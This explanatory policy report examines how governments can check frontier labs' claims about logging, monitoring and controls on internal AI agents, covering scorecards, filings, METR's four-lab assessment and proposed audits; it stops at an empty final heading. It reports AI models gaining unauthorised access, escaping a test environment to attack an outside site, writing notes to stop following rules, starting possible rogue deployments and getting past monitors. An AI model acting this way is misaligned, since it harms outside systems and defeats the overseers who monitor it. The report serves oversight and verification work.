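# How governments without frontier AI labs can check what labs say about their internal agent safeguards

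## What labs claim about their internal agents and what checking a claim requires

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. They sell access to these models and also use them internally. Internal deployment means any use of a model within the company that developed it, even if the model is never released to the public. An internal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own inside the company that built it. Labs say they keep these agents under control with internal safeguards, such as logging, monitoring and access limits, which should detect, block or contain harmful actions. Most of the leading labs are in the United States. A government elsewhere may have good reason to ask whether the safeguards work as the labs say, but it usually has no inspectors at the labs and no legal power to send them.

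### What internal agents do

An employee gives an internal agent a goal in ordinary language and permission to use certain files, tools and computers. Working on its own, the agent writes and runs code, reads the results and corrects its mistakes, and it may hand parts of the job to other agents. Much of this work is on the software the lab uses to train and test its next models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in a filing for its share offering that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Code is only part of research, though, and a person may have directed every line of it. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's 26% figure, which comes closer to measuring independence. "Leads" here means roughly that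 Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In February the share was under 1%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), which also explains how Anthropic made the estimate using its own models. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude study how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then graded the degree of automation. None of the work reached the top grade, full autonomy.

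When a lab says that it monitors its agents, it mostly means that software does, because there is too much activity for people to watch directly. According to Anthropic's figures for August, reported by 凤凰网, its agents made over a billion decisions, and a real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system reads finished work, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

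### Why other countries have a stake before release

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, argued in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful model can endanger outsiders while only its maker has it. Thieves may steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees may misuse it in secret. An agent may pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights off the company's machines. METR therefore considers the usual timing of product safety rules wrong for powerful AI. Those rules usually apply when a product goes on sale, because that is when it can hurt someone.

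Distance offers little protection against any of this. Thieves can run a stolen model anywhere, and an agent with an internet connection can reach a computer abroad as easily as one next door. If an agent damages the training of a later model, the flaw reaches every country where the lab sells that model. The eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considered in August 2026 include undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions within major governments, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

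Smaller harms have already occurred. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside firm's test environment open to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's models had earlier escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. No customer was using a product in any of these cases. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of the most serious harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

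### One claim, four kinds of statement

Suppose a lab publishes this invented sentence: "every internal agent session is logged, and at least 99% are reviewed by an automated monitor". It makes several separate claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for checking another.

The sentence makes an existence claim, that a log and a monitor are in place. "Every" and "at least 99%" are coverage claims, about how much agent activity each safeguard applies to. The present tense suggests an operation claim, that the safeguards ran as described over a given period, but the lab has named no period. An effectiveness claim would state that the monitor catches the harm it is meant to catch. The sentence does not make that claim, though many readers will think it does.

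| Kind of claim | In the example | Evidence a checker needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The lab has a log and an automated monitor | System documents, settings, a demonstration on a given day | The lab's engineers and security staff |
| Coverage | All sessions reach the log and at least 99% reach the monitor | A definition of "session", a list of exemptions, a count of sessions from some source other than the log | The lab, and in part the cloud company if the lab rents its computers |
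| Operation | Both ran this way from, say, January to June | Dated records for the whole period, including outages and changed settings, from which the checker picks a sample | The lab |
| Effectiveness | The monitor would flag a harmful session and someone would act in time | Trials with staged harmful sessions, and a history of what the monitor did in real incidents | The lab, and outside testers if the lab lets them run trials |

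Auditors have long used part of this distinction. When they examine a company's accounts or computer security, they ask whether each control (their word for a safeguard) is designed well enough to do its job if staff run it as written. They ask separately whether staff ran it that way consistently. SOC 2, a common American format for security audits, therefore comes in two versions. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on design at a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six months or a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. A claim of "operating effectiveness", as auditors call it, is an operation claim in the terms used here, because a monitor can run without a break for a year and still miss serious misbehavior.

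A safeguard can exist and still not run on a large share of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, and the lapse lasted eleven months. The chats came from contractors, not internal agents, but the lesson applies to both. An inspector who saw such filters working elsewhere in the company at any time in those months would have confirmed that they existed but learned nothing about the contractor traffic.

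A coverage claim depends on how the lab counts the total. If the lab in the example counts sessions by counting entries in its log, the log will cover 100% of sessions by definition. A checker therefore needs an independent count, perhaps from the records of computer use. At a billion decisions a month, the remaining 1% would be around ten million, so the checker should also ask whether these are scattered at random or all come from one team whose agents have unusually wide permissions.

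Real statements are often vaguer than the invented one. Anthropic wrote in August that it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring "to cover most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This candidly concedes that some usage is not covered, but outsiders can't tell how much. The company also wrote that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations, and only afterwards. As thezvi noted, its risk report describes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. After the July incidents, US congressman Rep. Casar asked the company for details, and a follow-up letter from his office listed questions it had not fully answered. These included which period, models and kinds of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Even a member of the national legislature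 in the company's home country could not get complete answers about coverage.

Effectiveness is the hardest to establish. A block rate of one action in 47,000 could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To learn more, someone has to stage harmful behaviour and count how much of it the monitor flags, or study real failures such as the July incidents. Anthropic found those incidents because a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review old tests, and none of its routine checks had caught them first. Effectiveness also depends on how people respond to warnings. Anthropic reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

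The labs hold nearly all of this evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point about how far AI speeds up AI development. It concludes that public tests of models cannot show this and that the evidence must come from within the companies. An outsider whom a lab lets in can have some influence. METR (2026) reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report from February and expected the company to revise the public text in line with its updated review. METR has also carried out an assessment inside four labs. In each case the lab decided whether to give METR access.

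### Why tests of a released model are weak evidence

A government without inside access can test the models that labs sell. These tests are worth doing, and METR calls them probably necessary even though it criticizes them. They show what a model can do and how it tends to behave, which helps in judging how strong the safeguards on related internal models should be, but they show very little about those safeguards.

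A lab may use a different model internally from the ones it releases. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best public model. Axios reported that staff used it "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to sell. The practice may be innocent, but it means that a foreign institute could test every Claude model on the market without testing one that does a large part of the company's internal work.

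*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that an internally deployed system may have different safeguards, tools and permissions from the public version, even when the model is the same. The public version typically has filters that stop it from helping with, for example, an attack on a computer network. The risk from an internal agent depends on which company systems it can change and whether anyone sees the record of what it does. A government can't learn either by questioning the public chatbot, because both depend on how the lab has set up its own computers and staff.

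### Who has access now

Two government bodies have access agreements with the leading American labs, under which the labs give them models or information that the public does not get. Both are AI safety institutes in the broad sense, meaning government-backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models for evaluation with their safeguards reduced or removed,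 which helps CAISI find the worst a model could do but means the tests don't assess the safeguards. Nothing in the announcement concerns a lab's own logs, monitors or access limits, but the agreements provide for research and information sharing, so CAISI's staff may well learn something about internal safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and other governments aren't entitled to the results.

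Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has evaluated more than 30 models, according to a commentary for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs. It has examined safeguards that limit what the public can do with a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, for example, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. Its known work, like CAISI's, is mainly testing models. It is unclear whether the institute has also examined a lab's controls on internal agents, perhaps in confidence.

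The British case is more instructive for other governments, because Britain has no more legal power over a company in San Francisco than most of them do. CEPA notes that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. It gained access by being useful and early. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States to receive access for a safety evaluation, and it published its findings within a week.

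Much of what made this possible is hard to copy. The institute had money and political backing from the start, and it hired from Google DeepMind's London office and other leading labs, which helped to build trust with the companies. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set it up, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government is "very robust" and depends on Britain's place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing network that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. India, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union are not members. Voluntary access can also end if a lab or the US government changes its mind. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Britain has shown that a foreign government can obtain models to test without the power to demand them, but there is no public sign that it has obtained what it would need to check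 the invented claim, which is a count of sessions and the right to choose which ones to read.

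## Public scorecards and company filings

A government without an access agreement can still read the safety policies, reports on new models, blog posts and investor filings that labs publish. This takes little more than staff time, and non-profit groups have already read much of this material and used it to score the labs.

### Guidelight's scores for five companies

Guidelight AI Standards is a non-profit founded by Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and Page Hedley, a former policy adviser there. Private donors fund it, according to the advocacy group Encode AI. In August 2026, Guidelight rated five companies from 0 to 5 on each of six practices. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 2.50 overall, Google 1.50, xAI 0.83 and Meta 0.67. No company scored above 3 on any practice.

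The two decimal places overstate the precision of the scores. The overall figures match the averages of six whole-number scores, with totals of 15, 15, 9, 5 and 4 out of a possible 30. If they were calculated that way, xAI leads Meta by the equivalent of one point on one practice, and a single new document could reverse the order. The tie at the top may also hide large differences. A company can reach 15 with three 3s and three 2s, or with five 3s and a 0, and a government worried about the practice that scored 0 could not see the problem from the average.

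Guidelight has also criticized one of the companies it scores. In May 2026 it co-wrote a letter to investors in SpaceX, xAI's owner, about "unpriced risks" from xAI's safety record. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it gives officials a reason to trace each score to its source documents before quoting it.

### No safeguard, or no disclosure

When an assessor finds no public information about a safeguard, the company may lack it or may have it without disclosing it, and both happen. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of the scorecard discussed below, lists "no public control plan found" for several companies. Another company had also published no plan, but had told the institute privately in a survey that it had ways to contain an incident quickly. On missing safeguards, *'We can't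 trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Labs have good reasons to say little about their safeguards. A detailed account of a monitor could help someone evade it, and a lab can be sued over a precise promise.

The weight given to a missing disclosure should therefore depend on how much the company usually publishes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all labs have some safeguard, that 60% of those announce it, and that no lab claims a safeguard it lacks. A lab that has announced nothing then has a 29% chance of having the safeguard. If only 10% of the labs with the safeguard announce it, the chance is 47%, close to the initial 50%. For the same reason, an omission from Anthropic's long risk reports is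 stronger evidence that a safeguard is missing than the same omission by a company that publishes almost nothing.

For a ministry deciding whether it can rely on a safeguard, one that nobody will describe is no better than one that doesn't exist. The difference matters if the ministry wants to know what to ask the lab to change, and the easiest way to find out is to write to the lab and ask.

### What the Future of Life Institute learned by asking

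The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent 35 questions to each of nine companies for the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It also collected public evidence on them up to June 3. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the index began that xAI had not replied.

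Seven outside experts then judged the evidence, which the institute had sorted into 37 indicators in six domains. They gave letter grades on the American scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

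| Company | Guidelight, overall (0 to 5) | Future of Life Institute, overall | Same index, "Existential Safety" domain | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.50 | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes |
| Google | 1.50 | C (2.01) | D | Yes |
| xAI | 0.83 | F (0.65) | F | No |
| Meta | 0.67 | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes |

Both groups put the same three companies on top and disagree about the bottom two. But the overall grade in the index has very little to do with internal agents. Only one of the 37 indicators is specifically about controls on models during internal use. It belongs to the "Existential Safety" domain, alongside indicators for the company's long-term strategy, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The experts grade whole domains, so the internal controls have no grade of their own. A D+ in this domain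 may mean weak monitoring or the lack of a convincing plan for much more powerful AI, and the reviewers' comments are mostly about the plan. Elsewhere in the index, a company can gain credit for watermarking its output, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, or returning the survey.

The survey answers are more useful than the grades, since three of the questions concern internal deployment. OpenAI answered that a monitor based on one of its most capable models reviews its coding agents' actions and alerts staff to any that may go against the user's intent or break company rules. OpenAI wrote that the monitor runs "across all standard internal coding agent deployments" and sees the agents' full conversation history, including their reasoning.

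This statement is better than most because OpenAI claims that the monitor exists, gives some technical detail, and makes a claim about its coverage that an outsider can at least examine. The words "standard" and "coding" limit what "all" covers, and OpenAI did not say how much agent work falls outside those limits. It also did not say how long the monitor had run this way or at what rate it catches bad behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that outside safety testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use, so any findings came too late to protect the company during that period.

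Another respondent ticked boxes for keeping a log of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and monitoring live. Ticked boxes make companies easy to compare, but companies can also tick them easily. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Whether anyone has checked

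An assessor who can't inspect a safeguard can still ask whether somebody else has. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management, took this approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. In these frameworks, companies set out which dangers they will look for in their models and what they will do about them. The criteria cover both internal audits, in which employees who don't run a safeguard check the people who do, and external audits, in which an outside body does the checking.

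SaferAI's researchers found that gaps in what companies write about governance reduce confidence that the companies will carry out their commitments consistently. They also found that companies could score much higher just by copying their peers' best practices. They concluded that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have a limited basis for judging whether current practice is adequate.

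The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar view half a year later. Anthropic's framework commits it to third-party audits, yet a reviewer of its risk assessments saw "no independent audit". Reviewers found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework, and no audit body at xAI. Google DeepMind had told the institute that all the policies, processes and technical safeguards its framework required were "fully implemented and operational". Only someone with non-public access, like the access METR had at four labs, could test that claim.

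A government shouldn't count the institute's grades on safety frameworks and SaferAI's assessment as two separate findings. The institute's panel did its own grading, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. If SaferAI missed a document, the panel may well have missed it too.

A company can also rewrite the promises in its framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the largest AI companies have weakened key commitments as their models have become more powerful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. An official who relies on a framework should at least keep dated copies of it.

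### When a false statement would be expensive

A lab risks little by exaggerating in a voluntary survey, but more by making the same statement to people who can sue or to customers whom a regulator protects. A statement to either of these groups deserves extra weight if it is specific enough to be proved false and somebody has the power to investigate whether it is true.

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if that document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive. The company's directors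 and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay, which gives them a strong reason to check the text. The SEC can also bring its own cases.

Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions comes from a company filing. It gives a specific figure for a specific month, and it matters to investors, so it is more credible than the same number in an interview would be. But the figure measures how much work the agents do, so it gives a government no more reason to believe what Anthropic says elsewhere about how it monitors them.

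Company filings are generally more useful for admissions of risk than for assurances about safeguards. A company protects itself by warning investors that its safeguards may fail, and has little to gain by promising in the same document that they work. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack, including the complaint that the risk warnings in its filings were inadequate. The judge let the SEC proceed over a "security statement" on the company's website, which described its access controls and password rules in specific terms. A lab's web page about its monitoring could therefore also expose it to liability under securities law, if the page is concrete and investors rely on it. However, the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and no court ever decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The legal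 risk of publishing a false claim depends on whether the regulator is willing to sue or private investors are willing to sustain a long case.

Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove intent, and it can demand documents and testimony. In 2020 it accused Zoom, the video-call company, of telling users that it encrypted recorded meetings as soon as they ended, when some recordings stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. Customers could not have seen this from outside, just as they cannot see a lab's internal logs. Zoom settled and agreed to have an independent assessor examine its security every two years.

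The FTC may find it harder to challenge a lab's claim about its internal agents, because it would have to show that the claim matters to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care whether its maker logs what its own coding agents do. Showing this might be easier if the lab had used the claim to win over a cautious business customer, such as a small medical practice.

Other governments can read the results of these US processes but can't start them. Registration statements are free online, and the SEC later publishes its staff's letters questioning the company about them. The FTC publishes its complaints and settlements, but an assessor's report under a settlement normally goes to the commission, not the public. A 2006 US law lets the FTC use its investigative powers to help a foreign consumer agency, but the FTC can decline. A state investment fund that bought a lab's shares could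 sue for its losses, like any other buyer.

### Which claims public material can support

Public material is most useful for establishing that a safeguard exists. A government can reasonably believe that a lab has a monitor when the lab has described it in some detail to several audiences, many employees know whether the description is true, and a lie could harm the lab. OpenAI's account of its coding-agent monitor comes close to meeting these conditions.

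A government can use scorecards and filings to establish what coverage a lab has claimed, but not whether the figure is right. An official can still compare the wording from one report to the next, notice when "all" becomes "most", and ask the lab to explain a word such as "standard". Checking a claim that a safeguard operated throughout a period requires dated records from the whole period. A scorecard can't supply these records, and a filing could at most make it legally risky for the lab to say falsely that they exist.

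Public evidence on effectiveness is mainly useful for showing that a safeguard failed. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing episodes, so their admissions are among the most credible things they publish, and reports filed with regulators may contain more of them. In September 2026, *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026) described six episodes that OpenAI had disclosed. One of its research models had written itself a note to stop following the rules, and another had uploaded files to the internet to cite later as evidence. A foreign official can be fairly sure that these things happened, but cannot estimate how many similar episodes OpenAI's staff missed.

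## METR's 2026 assessment inside four labs and the proposal for full audits

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let an outside group, METR, see some information they leave out of their public statements and assess the danger from their internal agents. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published the results on May 19. It was a pilot with no established template, and METR was frank about its weaknesses. A government that can't send its own inspectors may have to rely on work like this, so the terms of METR's access matter nearly as much as its findings.

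### What METR saw

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose before METR released the public report.

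Most earlier outside evaluations examined a single model around the time of its release. METR assessed each company as a whole, on a schedule independent of model releases, which suits internal agents better.

METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it survive a serious effort by the company to find it and shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments that were larger and harder to shut down to become more plausible within months.

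The evidence on safeguards came partly from the companies and partly from METR's own work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, said that the labs' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and they could be made to fail. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of its monitoring and security systems, and found several weaknesses that were new to the company's defenders or to outsiders. METR judged that it would have been very hard for the models of the time to defeat the monitors.

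A test like that provides evidence of whether safeguards work, which scorecards and filings almost never do. But it covered only part of one company's systems, and an Anthropic employee had arranged it separately from the pilot. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. That page lists no similar test at Google or Meta.

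METR took other facts from the companies on trust. It concluded that monitors can learn a lot by reading a model's reasoning, partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. METR also ran experiments that bear on this point, but a foreign official who accepts the conclusion is still relying in part on the labs' word, which METR found believable.

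### How independent the pilot was

No company had the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, since some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval. A review published as late as October 2026 was still done under the older kind of terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews that the company accepts.

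The pilot partly reintroduced that problem by allowing what METR called a silent exit. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, even after reading its private report, and METR would not mention its participation. A company with something to hide had the most reason to leave, so it is mildly reassuring that these four stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

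Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. Some supporting detail was therefore removed without a note. METR's assurance that nothing else important is missing probably holds for its broad conclusion. It is less useful to someone with a narrower question, such as how much of one lab's agent activity reaches a monitor, because a figure that METR considered minor may be the one that person needs.

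METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This should worry a government less than any other term of the assessment, because public audit offices routinely let the bodies they examine correct facts in a draft. METR could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing a list of the edits.

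METR also disclosed that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It had also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with them. The lack of comparisons is a problem for a government that buys from one particular lab. If three of the four labs had good monitoring and the fourth did not, a cautious statement about all four could be accurate and still fail to warn a government buying from the fourth.

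METR was not paid for any of this restraint. It is funded by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though the labs do give it a large amount of free model use. It can't accept donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI. In the six months to August 2026 it raised around $71 million in commitments, so losing any one donor is unlikely to force it to close.

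Gyges (2026) takes a harsher view, concluding in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

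The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR had access only for as long as each company allowed it. The point about social ties is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have left that out, but we can't tell from this what METR chose not to write elsewhere.

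### What came after the pilot

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second four-lab report seems to have appeared by early December. METR's *Updates* list does not include one, though this is weak evidence because it omits the first report too.

The delay matters because the findings are going out of date quickly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led almost none of the company's research in February, when the pilot began, and that most of Claude's shift towards more independent work came afterwards.

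Meanwhile, METR has gained deeper access to one company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

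| | Older terms (October misalignment review) | Four-lab pilot | Terms Anthropic announced in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal version of one risk report | Each lab's best internal model, with non-public facts about use and monitoring | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do |
| Could the company stop publication? | Yes | No, but it could withdraw silently | No |
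| What could it redact? | Anything | Any non-public information about itself | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| What METR could say about redactions | METR reported that there were none | METR noted those it judged highly relevant | METR may describe them and say whether it thinks them justified |

The terms improve from left to right, at least on paper, but the first big publication from inside Anthropic did not quite match the right-hand column. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The mismatch may be because the work started in August, before the October announcement.

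METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and did not cover safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders have little way to judge which figure in that range is right.

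So METR had more access than in the pilot but could show readers less of the evidence it relied on. This may happen again whenever assessors get deeper access, because the most revealing evidence is often what a lab least wants its competitors to see. METR did get permission to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers see where its argument depends on evidence they can't check.

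### What a full audit would add

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits more demanding than the pilot, which began a month later. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information and would examine internal deployment as well as products.

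This definition covers both verification and evaluation against a standard. If a company claimed that an automated monitor reviews at least 99% of its internal agent sessions, verification would establish whether that was true. Evaluation would establish whether 99% is enough, given what agents can access in the other 1%. A company could pass one and fail the other, and nobody has yet agreed on a standard for the evaluation.

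Lead author Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. The listed contributors include three METR employees, two from SaferAI and Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler. The proposal is well informed as a result, but some of the people who helped write it might one day carry out these audits or score the companies that undergo them. A government should want accountants, regulators and others from outside this small group to review it too.

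Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Scope | Access and trust | What the result can support | Advice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Limited confidence in that system | Starting point for all frontier AI; already the peak of current practice |
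| AAL-2 | Risks across the company | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | More confidence in the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | High confidence, short of excluding serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Auditors have enough evidence to test for deception | Auditors can rule out deception that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

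To check the invented claim, an AAL-1 auditor might ask the lab for its session count and test the monitor on a few examples. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the log with computer-use records, interview the engineers and look for exempted teams. An auditor at the top level would also have to be confident that the lab had no undisclosed second group of computers. This requires technical evidence from the machines themselves, which is one reason the highest levels cannot yet be achieved.

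METR's pilot falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It resembles AAL-2 because METR looked at whole companies and how they monitored agents, and used internal models and private incident reports. In those respects it went beyond what Brundage and colleagues had described as the peak of practice. But its reliance on the companies puts it closer to AAL-1, since they supplied much of the evidence about monitoring and METR directly tested only part of one company's defences.

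The assessment also lacked features an audit needs at any level. METR was estimating a risk, so it did not judge a list of company claims one by one. There were no agreed criteria that a lab could fail. The assessment considered one danger, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four broad categories: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms that emerge across society. Participants could also leave. METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

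The pilot gives a ministry checking a particular claim fairly good reason to believe that these labs had monitors, and some reason to believe that the monitors caught real misbehaviour. It is much harder to learn from the pilot what the monitors at a named lab covered. A one-month window also provides little evidence about whether a safeguard ran without a gap for half a year.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that formal audits are the right next step. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other labs could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could form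 their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

This disagreement matters for how a government spends its money. A country with a strong technical institute would gain more from published evidence, which its own experts could reanalyze, while a country without one might prefer a verdict from an auditor it had reason to trust. But Cotra's objection applies less to logging and monitoring than to the risk of losing control in general, because a claim such as "99% of sessions reached a monitor between January and June" is either true or false once the lab has defined a session.

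A lab's internal auditors could save an outside auditor a lot of work. They can count sessions every month, keep the records and note every outage, which an outside auditor can't do after the fact. International auditing standards let outside auditors use such work after judging the internal team's competence, objectivity and methods. To help judge objectivity, the outside auditor can check whether the internal team answers to the board or to the executives who run the agents. The outside auditor should also repeat part of the work and remains responsible for the final opinion. An internal audit alone still leaves governments relying on the company's own account.

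### Why labs limit access

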